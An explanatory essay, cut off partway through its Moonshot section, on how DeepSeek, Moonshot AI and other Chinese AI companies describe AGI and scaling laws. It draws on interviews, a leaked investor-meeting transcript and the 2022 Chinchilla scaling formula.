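# What Chinese frontier AI companies say about AGI and scaling, and how far they mean it

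## AGI, scaling laws and the five companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Five Chinese companies say they are building it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and StepFun. All five make large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and each has described a route from those models to AGI. Much of the argument over these routes is about scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data or computation. A further goal is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every area. Alibaba uses the term for AI that also improves itself.

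Neither term has a definition shared across the field, and speakers can use them differently even at a single event. On 10 January 2026, shortly after Zhipu's stock-market debut, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told the audience that a computer's powers of storage, programming and search might together produce "superintelligence". According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he meant something that perhaps exceeds people "in certain areas", a standard that a chess program would meet. Lin Junyang, who spoke as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, set a much harder test on the panel that followed. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), another English version of the event, he ties true AGI to the rare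 problems that nobody else has managed to solve. A company's announcement that AGI is close therefore means little unless one knows which definition it is using.

Translation also makes it harder to tell exactly what was said. Geopolitechs translates Tang as saying that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", while ChinaTalk has him saying that it "might still be widening". These look like translations of the same remark, but the second is much gloomier. ChinaTalk's editors also cut a 40-page Chinese transcript to half its length.

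### How the models work

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a huge amount of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

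A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller blocks, called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. The computation needed then depends mostly on the activated parameters, the ones used for a given token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2025, has a trillion parameters in total. Its successor K3, from a year later, has 2.8 trillion, according to Caixin Global, the English-language service of a Chinese business news group. Both are open-weight models, meaning Moonshot published the trained files for anyone to run. Headlines report the total number of parameters, which is a poor guide to what a model costs to train or use.

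In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a machine can check the result. Engineers call such checkable scores verifiable rewards. Tang gave an example in his talk at the summit. After Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025, users found that its code was too full of bugs to produce a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a one-sentence request. Zhipu's engineers collected a large number of programming environments, let the model practise in them, and added worked examples for it to imitate. Tang reported very good scores afterwards on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Because Zhipu combined the practice with the examples, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement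 learning.

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes out before its final answer. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it can split a problem that is too hard to answer at once into parts it can manage.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and takes many steps to finish a task. According to ChinaTalk's summary of a talk by Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, K2 can keep going for 200 to 300 tool calls. Even a small error rate matters over that many steps. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist on the January panel, warned that errors compound exponentially when agents work in a chain, and the same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single agent. If an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right and never notices a mistake, its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is about 13 percent.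 At 99.9 percent per step, the chance rises to about 82 percent. A modest improvement in the underlying model can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that people will pay for.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computation. The best-known version dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

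L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A low loss means the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the scale of these penalties, while the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain if both penalties were zero.

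Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of the 0.08. Halving that term takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times the data. Neither variable can fully replace the other. With N fixed, for example, no amount of text brings the loss below E + A/N^α. Training computation grows roughly with the product of N and D, so it is sensible to raise both together. Ten times the computation then removes about 30 percent of the reducible error (the sum of the parameter and data terms), and a hundred times removes about half.

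E is a floor under prediction error, and it exists because text is partly unpredictable. Two competent writers will finish the same sentence differently, and no amount of intelligence lets a reader know which ending is coming. The formula has no term for what a model can do at a given loss, so E doesn't set a limit on ability. AGI might arrive well above the floor, or a model might sit almost on the floor and still lack something that AGI requires. E is also an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an infinite model, and its value depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. The formula also describes only dense models, because a mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an activated parameter count, and a single N can't represent both.

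The returns in this formula diminish from the start. Geopolitechs wrote in its introduction to the January panel that the scaling law's marginal returns were beginning to diminish. That could be a recent change if the curve has become flatter than the formula predicts. But a company that spends ten times as much as last time for a smaller gain may be getting the gain the 2022 law predicts.

### What people mean when they say scaling works

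The 2022 formula covers only pretraining, but "scaling" has since come to cover two other uses of computation. A company can scale reinforcement learning by giving the model more tasks and more attempts at them. It can also use more computation while the model is answering, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or try a problem many times, which is called test-time scaling. Lin told the January panel that reinforcement learning was still in its early days and that nobody had yet fully scaled its computation. He also asked whether a model could become smarter just by producing more tokens and thinking longer, and took OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models as a sign that it could. But he added that longer context often makes models dumber.

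None of this spending changes N or D. Reinforcement learning might keep improving models long after pretraining stopped doing so, so a striking result from reinforcement learning is not evidence that more pretraining would still help.

A second, more troublesome ambiguity is that "scaling optimism" can mean any of three claims. The first is only that scale still helps, meaning that more parameters, data or computation will make a model better than it would otherwise be. The second is that scale is necessary, meaning that nobody will reach AGI without much more of these things. The third is that scale is enough, meaning that existing methods will reach AGI given the resources, without any further major discovery.

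Someone who thinks that scale is enough for AGI, and that present models fall short of it, must also think that scale still helps. Otherwise the claims are largely independent. One can consistently think that AGI needs both vast computation and two or three ideas that nobody has had yet. One can also think that scaling alone would eventually produce AGI but that a cleverer method will get there first, in which case scale is enough but not necessary.

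The claims also differ in how they can be tested. Researchers can test whether scale still helps by training a bigger model and checking whether it performs better. The 2022 formula is evidence of this kind, at least within the range of sizes that DeepMind's researchers tried. A single small-scale system that did the work of AGI would refute the claim that scale is necessary. The claim that scale is enough is much harder to refute, because a believer can blame any failure so far on insufficient scale.

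On the January panel, Tang granted that scaling "still brings value" and that one can go from 10 terabytes of data to 30 or 100. But he asked whether the improvement would justify another one or two billion dollars, and he called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. His complaint is about the price, which leaves open whether scale would be enough for someone with unlimited money.

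In his keynote that day, he spoke both of scaling what is known, by adding data and probing for the ceiling, and of "scaling the unknown" (in ChinaTalk's translation), meaning paradigms that nobody has discovered. If the search for new paradigms counts as scaling, the claim that scale is enough is almost impossible to deny, but it is informative only if "scale" means more of something we already know how to make.

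A company's circumstances may also influence what it claims about scaling. Lin thought that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's, and added that delivering existing commitments used up most of what his own side had. By the 2022 formula, that much extra computing power would cut the reducible error by 30 to 50 percent if all of it went into pretraining. The gap is a severe handicap if scale is necessary, but a good laboratory can live with it if the remaining progress depends on ideas. A laboratory short of chips therefore has a reason to hope that progress depends on ideas, while a company that sells computing power has the opposite incentive. Alibaba has both incentives because it has a large cloud business and a limited supply of chips.

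### The five companies

| Company | Founded | Leading figure | Owner or main backers | Models | Stock-market status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Liang; Tencent; CATL | DeepSeek | Unlisted on latest reports; preparing for Shanghai |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Yang; Alibaba; Tencent | Kimi | Unlisted on latest reports; reported confidential application in Hong Kong |
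| Alibaba | 1999 | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Public shareholders | Qwen | Public in New York and Hong Kong |
| Zhipu AI (also Z.ai) | 2019 | Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist | Public shareholders; early backers include Meituan and Ant Group | GLM | Public in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, chief executive; Yin Qi, chairman | Shanghai government funds; Tencent; Qiming | Step | Unlisted; preparing for Hong Kong |

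DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its first funding round closed only in June 2026, and Liang invested the most, ahead of the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, the financial site Jinrongjie reported in *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). The same article, published in September, also reported that the brokerage CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's books for a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, though the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that precedes an application. A week later, AsiaOne cited two unnamed people in reporting that DeepSeek had hired a dealmaker as chief financial officer (*China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO*, 2026).

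Reports of Moonshot's IPO filing are also second-hand. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) dates the application to the start of September, and Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* credits the news to the Chinese outlet LatePost. A week later, Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reported that the company might also sell shares in Shanghai. Yang's control is better documented. Caixin Global, citing corporate filings, puts his share of the domestic company at about 51.8 percent.

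Zhipu spun out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019. It is the only one of the four start-ups whose shares already trade, and by June 2026 it was pursuing a second listing in mainland China, according to *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The names of its early backers come from a third-party summary of the listing documents, published by saranormous. Unlike the four start-ups, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company for which language models are one business among several. Lin told the summit that much of Qwen's work relates closely to Alibaba Cloud's customers.

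It is not quite clear who sets StepFun's technical course. Jiang, a former Microsoft vice president, founded the company in April 2023, and Yin, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026. Yicai Global's *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* says Yin is responsible for strategy and technological direction. But *阶跃星辰* (2026), a long profile published in late November by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), says Jiang is responsible for research and daily operations, and Yin for strategy, capital and consumer devices. The profile also says the company was still working towards its Hong Kong listing. StepFun's investors include Tencent, the venture firm Qiming, and funds of the Shanghai municipal and district governments, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

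The five companies are also connected through investors and personal ties. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun while training its own models. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, whose Kimi competes with Qwen, and Qiming has backed both Zhipu and StepFun. Yang Zhilin was a student in Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua, and Tang called him the best he had seen in years. Where the companies agree about AGI, their agreement therefore counts for somewhat less than it would if they were unconnected.

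## DeepSeek's route from language models through continual learning to AGI

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, expects language models to lead to AGI in a series of steps. The industry has already achieved one step, chain of thought, and is now working on another, agents. Next he wants continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after training ends, as a new employee does. A model with that ability could develop its own successor, and capable robots would come last.

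Liang described this roadmap to investors in an online meeting on 20 May 2026, and a transcript leaked two months later. Two interviews with Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business-news group 36Kr, show what he thought in May 2023 and July 2024. The interviews were for publication, whereas the host of the meeting asked the investors to keep sensitive figures private and not to share screen recordings. The investors were also about to put money into his company, which gave him a reason to sound sure of his plan.

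### What he said in 2023 and 2024

The first interview, Yu Lili's (于丽丽) *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), came out in the month Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, named its new AI company DeepSeek. Yu wrote that it was his first public interview in more than a decade in business. Liang told her that the company was going to build AGI. He said language models were probably a necessary step and already had some early traits of AGI, so DeepSeek would start with them and then move on to models with vision.

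He began with language because he thought human thinking might be a process of weaving language together, in which case a human-like AGI could come out of a language model. He offered this as a guess for DeepSeek to test. The guess matters because if thinking is made of language, a model that learns to continue human text has to learn something close to thinking. But if people think in some other way and only report the results in words, a model could learn to produce very good reports without the thinking behind them.

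Liang also thought that progress depended on models, data and computation. Techniques had kept changing since 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet revived research on neural networks, but these ingredients had stayed the same. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it was clear that the field would need a great deal of computation.

In July 2024, after DeepSeek had released its V2 model, an interviewer asked Liang why the company designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang replied that copying was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch applications quickly. He said DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and, with limited resources, had to get more ability out of the same computation before it could scale up to larger models. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories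 needed about four times as much computing power as the international leaders for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to the use of data.

Liang saw efficiency as a way to afford more scaling, though people often treat it as an alternative. He made the same argument to the investors in 2026, saying that the less a model costs to run, the larger the model DeepSeek can train.

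In 2024 he did not yet have a roadmap to AGI. He said that opinions differed even inside DeepSeek, and that the company was betting on mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images, sound or video as well as text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to Go because they are closed systems in which a machine can check its answers, so a model may reach a high level by teaching itself. He was also open to the possibility that AGI would require multimodality and contact with the real human world. He said AGI could take two, five or ten years, but he expected it within the lifetimes of the people in the room.

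DeepSeek's bet on mathematics and code was the first to succeed. The company used reinforcement learning on problems in these fields, whose answers can be checked, to train R1, the chain-of-thought model that made it famous in January 2025.

### The leaked transcript

The investor meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Liang spoke for two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour.

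The gist of Liang's remarks to investors became public long before the transcript did. Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had told them he would put AGI research ahead of commercialisation. In June, the South China Morning Post had its own source for Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, which reported that Liang had returned to the AGI goal repeatedly during the meeting. He had said that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026), which covered the leak for the same newspaper in July, similarly described a founder pursuing an ultimate goal rather than short-term gains.

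The news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) that a PDF of the transcript spread through the industry on the night of 22 July. That same night, a Chinese outlet called "elsewhere" published 52 of Liang's remarks, collected from several sources, in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), and warned that some of the wording might differ slightly from the original. The remarks closely match the PDF, but the two may not be independent because they appeared within hours of each other.

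Huxiu (虎嗅) published the full text the next morning. In an editor's note, it explained that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI system had tidied it, without marking who was speaking. It warned that names, figures and phrasing might be wrong, that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text, and that Huxiu had not been able to check it against the recording.

Bloomberg's reporters could not verify the transcript either. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, got no immediate answer from the company, but their sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That is weak evidence that the remarks are real, since an invented transcript might have frustrated him just as much. 李 and 温 have stronger evidence from an institution that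 had invested in DeepSeek, which told them that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. One unnamed investor's word is not confirmation from the company, but together with the June report it makes the transcript a fair guide to what Liang argued, though a poor one to his exact words and numbers.

The Chinese text has evident errors, and translators have added to them. An investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and a coding agent that would catch up with "MILES", or reach the level of "Office" and "MIS". The transcription program probably misheard Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models. Momentum Works, a firm that publishes on Asia's digital economy, translated selected questions and answers and added a note that these terms refer to DeepSeek's own training software, but a company would not talk of catching up with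 its own training software.

In an exchange about the roadmap, "general intelligence" (通用智能) is probably another slip, this time for "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. An investor asks why continual learning has to come before "general intelligence", and in the Momentum Works translation Liang answers that building it by hand would be tiring, labour-intensive and poor value. Taken literally, this would make AGI a separate project for DeepSeek to start once continual learning is finished. But the investor was referring back to a passage earlier in the meeting where Liang had said almost the same thing about embodied intelligence.

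### Why chain of thought and agents stop short

Liang told the investors that the route to AGI was fairly clear and compared it to a staircase. The lowest step is the language model. Chain of thought was the step for 2025, because it let models solve harder problems, and agents were the step for 2026, because they can take on more kinds of work. An agent needs chain of thought, and chain of thought needs a language model to write it, so none of the earlier work is wasted.

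He also thinks that each new method makes AI more capable until it has solved all the problems within the method's reach, and that the gains then stop. He said chain of thought had already made AI better than the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming, but had not produced AGI. He expects that agents will likewise solve everything they can and still be unable to replace an employee.

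Liang sees context as the main obstacle. In his view, present AI already does better than people when a problem is clearly described and the model has complete background and instructions. Olympiad problems meet that condition almost perfectly because a few lines of text contain everything a contestant needs, but most work doesn't meet it. Liang pointed to the meeting itself, whose participants shared perhaps decades of background that no AI system had. So a system can beat the best mathematicians in a contest and still fail at an ordinary office job, because more reasoning does not help much when the model lacks the relevant facts.

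### The new employee

Liang gave the example of a new employee who spends two months getting to know the company and the job. After that, the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is. An AI system has not had those two months, so the boss has to tell it who Xiao Wang is, what his position is, where he is, how to find him and what to be careful about when doing so. The system can do the errand with all that information, but nobody can supply the full background to every task, so it cannot take over the employee's job. Liang argued that it could take over the job if it could spend two months learning about the company.

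The errand is not a very convincing example. An agent could look Xiao Wang up in the staff directory, and a company could let it search years of e-mails and meeting notes, so the boss would not have to explain everything. The argument is stronger for knowledge nobody has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late or whose objections the boss takes seriously. An employee learns this by making mistakes and remembering the corrections. A model with fixed parameters can keep notes, but it has to reread them each time, and they help only with what it knew to write down.

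Liang gives continual learning more weight than any other ability. He said DeepSeek's next model would have to learn continually to count as a new generation, and that until then the company could only make its models better, faster and cheaper. When an investor asked whether human taste and intuition would still matter once AI could improve itself, he replied that AI already had enough of both but lacked continual learning.

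Liang said that no one in the world had found a method of continual learning that really works, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. An investor asked when a breakthrough might come, and he gave no date. He said continual learning might need many techniques and warned against thinking of it as a single technology. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* emphasizes this warning and interprets the meeting as a request for investors to bet on the team's clarity of thought. Liang was nevertheless certain that the obstacle could be overcome, though he gave little argument for this. People learn on the job, so continual learning is possible in principle, but this does not establish whether a language model can do it or how long the research will take.

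The search takes up little of DeepSeek's resources. Liang compared it to a lucky dip (摸奖), where anyone can try and nobody knows who will draw the prize. It needs ideas and very few chips, and it has no full-time project team. (The transcript has him saying "CoT", short for chain of thought, here. That is probably another error, because the question was about continual learning.) He said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were instead labelling data, which means preparing and grading examples for training, because progress at the present stage depends on it. This division of work is sensible if nobody knows what to build, but it leaves investors with no project whose progress they could check, even though everything later in the roadmap depends on the search.

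### Self-improvement, then robots

Liang argued that a model that can learn continually will be able to do everything people can do, including AI research, so it could develop its own next version. He called this stage the singularity. The term usually means the point when AI progress moves beyond human control or understanding, but he expects a long, gradual change with no sudden jump. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he agreed, but added that progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up the research that improves AI.

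Change can be both gradual and non-linear, as with compound interest, which has no moment of take-off but still eventually produces enormous sums. It is unclear from the reply how fast DeepSeek expects the process to run. The speed depends on how much each model contributes to developing the next, and on how soon something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the process back.

An early version of this stage is already part of how DeepSeek works. According to the transcript, the company wants each model to be useful first to its own developers and only then to customers, because Liang thinks this is the fastest route to AGI. He was now certain that people would need AI's help to build AGI, though the models did not yet work on their own. He put general-purpose agents, above all coding agents, ahead of agents for finance or medicine. One reason, according to TechNode, is that coding agents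 could improve DeepSeek's own research as well as its products.

Another investor asked whether a model that learns from human data could ever know more than people have known. Liang thought it could, and pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had played a move no human had seen before. The example is encouraging for mathematics and code, where a machine can check the result as it can in Go, but less so for office work, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

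Liang acknowledged that people define AGI differently, and he used more than one test himself. When explaining what ability AI still lacked, he asked whether it could replace an employee. Later he said that, leaving robots aside, DeepSeek defined AGI, or hoped for it, as something that would help it produce the next version of its model. This second test is narrower than the usual definition because a system could be an excellent AI researcher and know nothing about running a hospital. Liang expects continual learning to make a model good at both kinds of work.

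Liang puts embodied intelligence last, mostly to save effort. If DeepSeek tried to build it now, people would have to do slow work that needs a lot of data and labour. After self-improvement, the models could do that work themselves. Liang called this the easiest order, one his staff could follow without overtime, and acknowledged that other people saw it differently. He doesn't rule out building robots earlier. The order of chain of thought and agents is much less flexible, because agents need chain of thought to work. TechNode's summary of the roadmap goes straight from continual learning to embodied intelligence, so it omits the self-improvement stage and Liang's main reason for leaving robots until the end.

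He does regard robots as the final destination. He said most people need food, clothing, housing and care, which a computer does not provide. If AI is to relieve people of labour, it must eventually be able to do housework or look after old people.

ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour conversation. The audience may partly explain this, since the investors asked most about training on Chinese chips. The omission is still striking, because the plan has AI systems developing their own successors.

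### What DeepSeek leaves out

Liang wants DeepSeek to work only on what he calls the main line (主线), which runs from language models through chain of thought and agents to continual learning. He excludes 3D and video generation. He recalled that after OpenAI showed its video model Sora, large and small companies rushed to build their own, and the small ones later gave up. He thought video generation was good business but had nothing to do with how intelligent a model can become, and DeepSeek would not take it up for the money.

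He also excludes world models, which predict how a physical or simulated environment will change, but with more reservations. According to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he calls them "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. In the Chinese transcript, he says only that they do not have much to do with the upper limit of intelligence "now" (现在), and when an investor questions this, he explains that he means the present stage. He adds that the term is vague and can apply to many things. Other companies dispute even this weaker judgement.

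Liang called multimodality a component of intelligence, like search, and said later versions of DeepSeek's V4 model would support it natively. A model without it cannot do certain tasks, but he saw no reason why its absence should prevent researchers from finding the right learning method. His view of multimodality is the clearest change from his earlier interviews. In 2023 he named models with vision as the next thing to build after language models, and in 2024 multimodality was one of DeepSeek's three bets and a possible requirement for AGI. By 2026 DeepSeek was building it mainly because products needed it.

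He also gave low priority to hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently. He classed it as a product problem that better post-training could reduce. That is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on agents, whose errors compound from one step to the next.

### Scale and the missing ability

Liang told the investors that he believes in scaling. He said that larger models work better and can do more kinds of things, and that he saw no limit to this. He said only a shortage of computing power had kept DeepSeek from training bigger models.

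One investor suggested that scaling language models would be enough to reach AGI. Liang did not accept this and said only that he had not seen an upper limit to scaling them, either at DeepSeek's level of ability or at that of the American companies. He clearly thinks that scale still helps. The rest of his roadmap implies that he doesn't think it is enough, because continual learning is a separate problem that nobody has a working method for yet, and he expects the answer to come more from ideas than from chips.

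Liang says that chain of thought and agents have limits and that scaling has none in sight. These claims are compatible if scale improves how well a model does the kinds of task it can already attempt, while a new step adds kinds of task that were out of reach. On this reading, a much larger model would solve harder olympiad problems and still not know who Xiao Wang is. Liang never quite says this, though, and his remark that scale makes new functions possible counts somewhat against it. Liang does not explain in the transcript why continual learning could not be one of those functions, so he may have mistaken a limit of present models for a limit of the method.

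His belief in scale has changed little since 2023, when he described models, data and computation as the constants of AI research. In 2024, when the interviewer mentioned growing doubts about the scaling law, he said he was relatively optimistic and the industry as a whole seemed to be meeting expectations. He also said that more investment does not necessarily bring more innovation. The search for continual learning is consistent with both remarks, because it requires ideas that more spending alone cannot produce, and larger models would still benefit from the result. By 2026 he had added a definite account of which ability was missing and what it would lead to.

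He had also become more careful about dates. In 2024 he had spoken of AGI taking two, five or ten years, but he did not repeat those figures when someone at the investor meeting asked how long it would take. He said Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps before the end of 2026, but that this would not be AGI, which must at least be able to learn continually. He also told the investors that his team would certainly succeed if it stayed together.

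## Moonshot AI's view that intelligence comes from a series of scaling laws

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, believes in scaling more firmly than the leaders of the other four companies. In February 2024 he told an interviewer that AI is essentially a set of scaling laws. Later that month Tencent News asked him how likely the scaling law was to fail eventually, and he answered "about 0". He has kept this belief but changed his mind several times about what to scale. He started with the length of text a model can read, then moved to reinforcement learning, and then to the amount a model learns from each token. With Kimi K3 in 2026, Moonshot also went back to making the model much bigger.

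When Yang finds that AI lacks an ability, he usually looks for another quantity to increase, whereas Liang Wenfeng thinks present AI lacks an ability that somebody still has to invent.

### The three levels

The fullest account of Yang's position is an interview that Overseas Unicorn, a publication of the Chinese investment firm Shixiang, ran on 21 February 2024. In the translation published in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he divides AGI technology into three levels. The lowest is next-token prediction combined with the scaling law. He thought every company shared this foundation, and that OpenAI was ahead because it had been investing in it for four or five years.

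The second level consists of two problems that nobody had solved. One is finding a general way to represent the world. An ordinary computer can store anything as zeros and ones, and Yang wanted a model that could take in anything as tokens. Language models could already handle a book or a video, but had difficulty with a large 3D world or all the files on a hard drive. The other is the shortage of data. Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged, by generating its own training data.

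The third level contains abilities that users notice, such as long context, planning over many steps, following instructions and acting as an agent. Yang expected companies to differ most at this level, because these abilities depend on how a company deals with the two problems below.

He therefore thought that a company had to choose an architecture that was both scalable, so that it kept improving with more computation, and general, so that it could in principle do every kind of task. He thought BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, was scalable but not general, because no amount of scaling would have enabled it to write an article. He dismissed diffusion, the method behind many image generators, for the same reason.

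Yang told Tencent News that he had learned a related rule while working at Google: researchers should not invent a new algorithm for a problem that scaling can solve, and a new algorithm is most valuable when it makes scaling work better. This rule lets him count many inventions as part of scaling. For example, he described mixture-of-experts models as a change to the scaling law, since they let a company add parameters without adding computation. In his view, everyone follows the scaling law, and companies compete by finding more efficient versions of it.

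He clearly held that scale still helps and is necessary. He said AGI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, because scale had to grow by at least another factor of 100 to 1,000. He also came close to saying that scale is enough when he told Tencent News that next-token prediction and the scaling law could do everything once the tokens could represent everything. But representing everything as tokens is one of his own unsolved problems, so even his boldest claim depended on a discovery that had not yet been made.

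### The forecast of 10^26

Yang also made a testable forecast. He estimated that the best models of early 2024 were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. He was "quite confident" that "we" would reach 10^26 within a year. He may have meant the whole industry, but if he meant Moonshot, he was far off.

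Pretraining takes about six operations per activated parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion activated parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the forecast, and K2 came out five months after the forecast's one-year period ended.

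Even K3 probably fell short of 10^26 FLOP. It activates 104.2 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so reaching that total in pretraining would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 used. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, though it is hard to say by how much.

In early 2024, Yang expected that chips would not be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. But two years later, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company knew it "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Yang's idea of scaling also shifted towards getting more out of the resources Moonshot had.

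### From long context to reinforcement learning

Moonshot began by scaling context length. Yang said in the Overseas Unicorn interview that every problem is a long-context problem, and he cited the history of language models as support. Word2vec, from 2013, used a context of about five words. Later designs raised this to about 20, then to several dozen, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, raised it to several thousand. By early 2024 models could read hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Yang thought existing problems would disappear at a billion. Kimi Chat could read 200,000 Chinese characters when it appeared in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later, according to Caixin Global.

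A context that long would be one answer to Liang's example of the new employee. Yang expected an assistant to keep its whole history with a user in context, so nobody would have to retrain the model for that person. On this view, a model can learn a job without any new method of learning if it has enough memory and uses it well. Yang knew that using that memory well was difficult, and said that accuracy at a given length had to improve along with the length.

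On 16 November 2024, Moonshot introduced K0-math, a model that used reinforcement learning to reason through math problems. Yang told journalists at the launch that scaling had plateaued. According to the translation in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, he said that high-quality data had become scarce and that more computing power might no longer help directly. He thought pretraining had room for another half or full generation of models, and that the leading laboratories would push it to its limit in 2025.

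Only nine months earlier, Yang had put the chance of failure at about zero. He told the journalists that it was "still about scaling", though this must have sounded like a retreat to anyone who understood the scaling law as the 2022 formula. He described AI development as alternating between two states. When algorithms and data are ready but computation is short, researchers build bigger systems. When data runs short, they need a different algorithm that lets growth resume. Reinforcement learning was such an algorithm because the model generates most of the data itself, and he thought people could achieve a great deal by labelling as few as 100 examples. In mathematics, at least, Moonshot had begun to rely less on outside data.

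The model still needs feedback on whether its reasoning is right, and Yang acknowledged that this made scoring its attempts much more demanding. K0-math also reasoned unnecessarily. When asked for one plus one, it raised the possibility of a trick, then worked through the sum with apples and again with hours before answering two.

Yang said that pretraining budgets of $1 billion one year, $10 billion the next and $100 billion after that might be unsustainable. He said reinforcement learning was starting from a lower base, so ideas would matter more than computing power for a long time, and he called this an advantage for Moonshot. The company was short of chips, so it had an interest in this being true. Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into K2, Caixin Global reports.

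### How Muon is meant to learn more from each token

With K2, Moonshot turned to token efficiency. In *Kimi K2*, the company reasons that good human text is increasingly limited, so the amount a model learns from each token is becoming a critical coefficient in scaling. One can picture this by adding a multiplier, k, to the 2022 formula:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/(kD)^β

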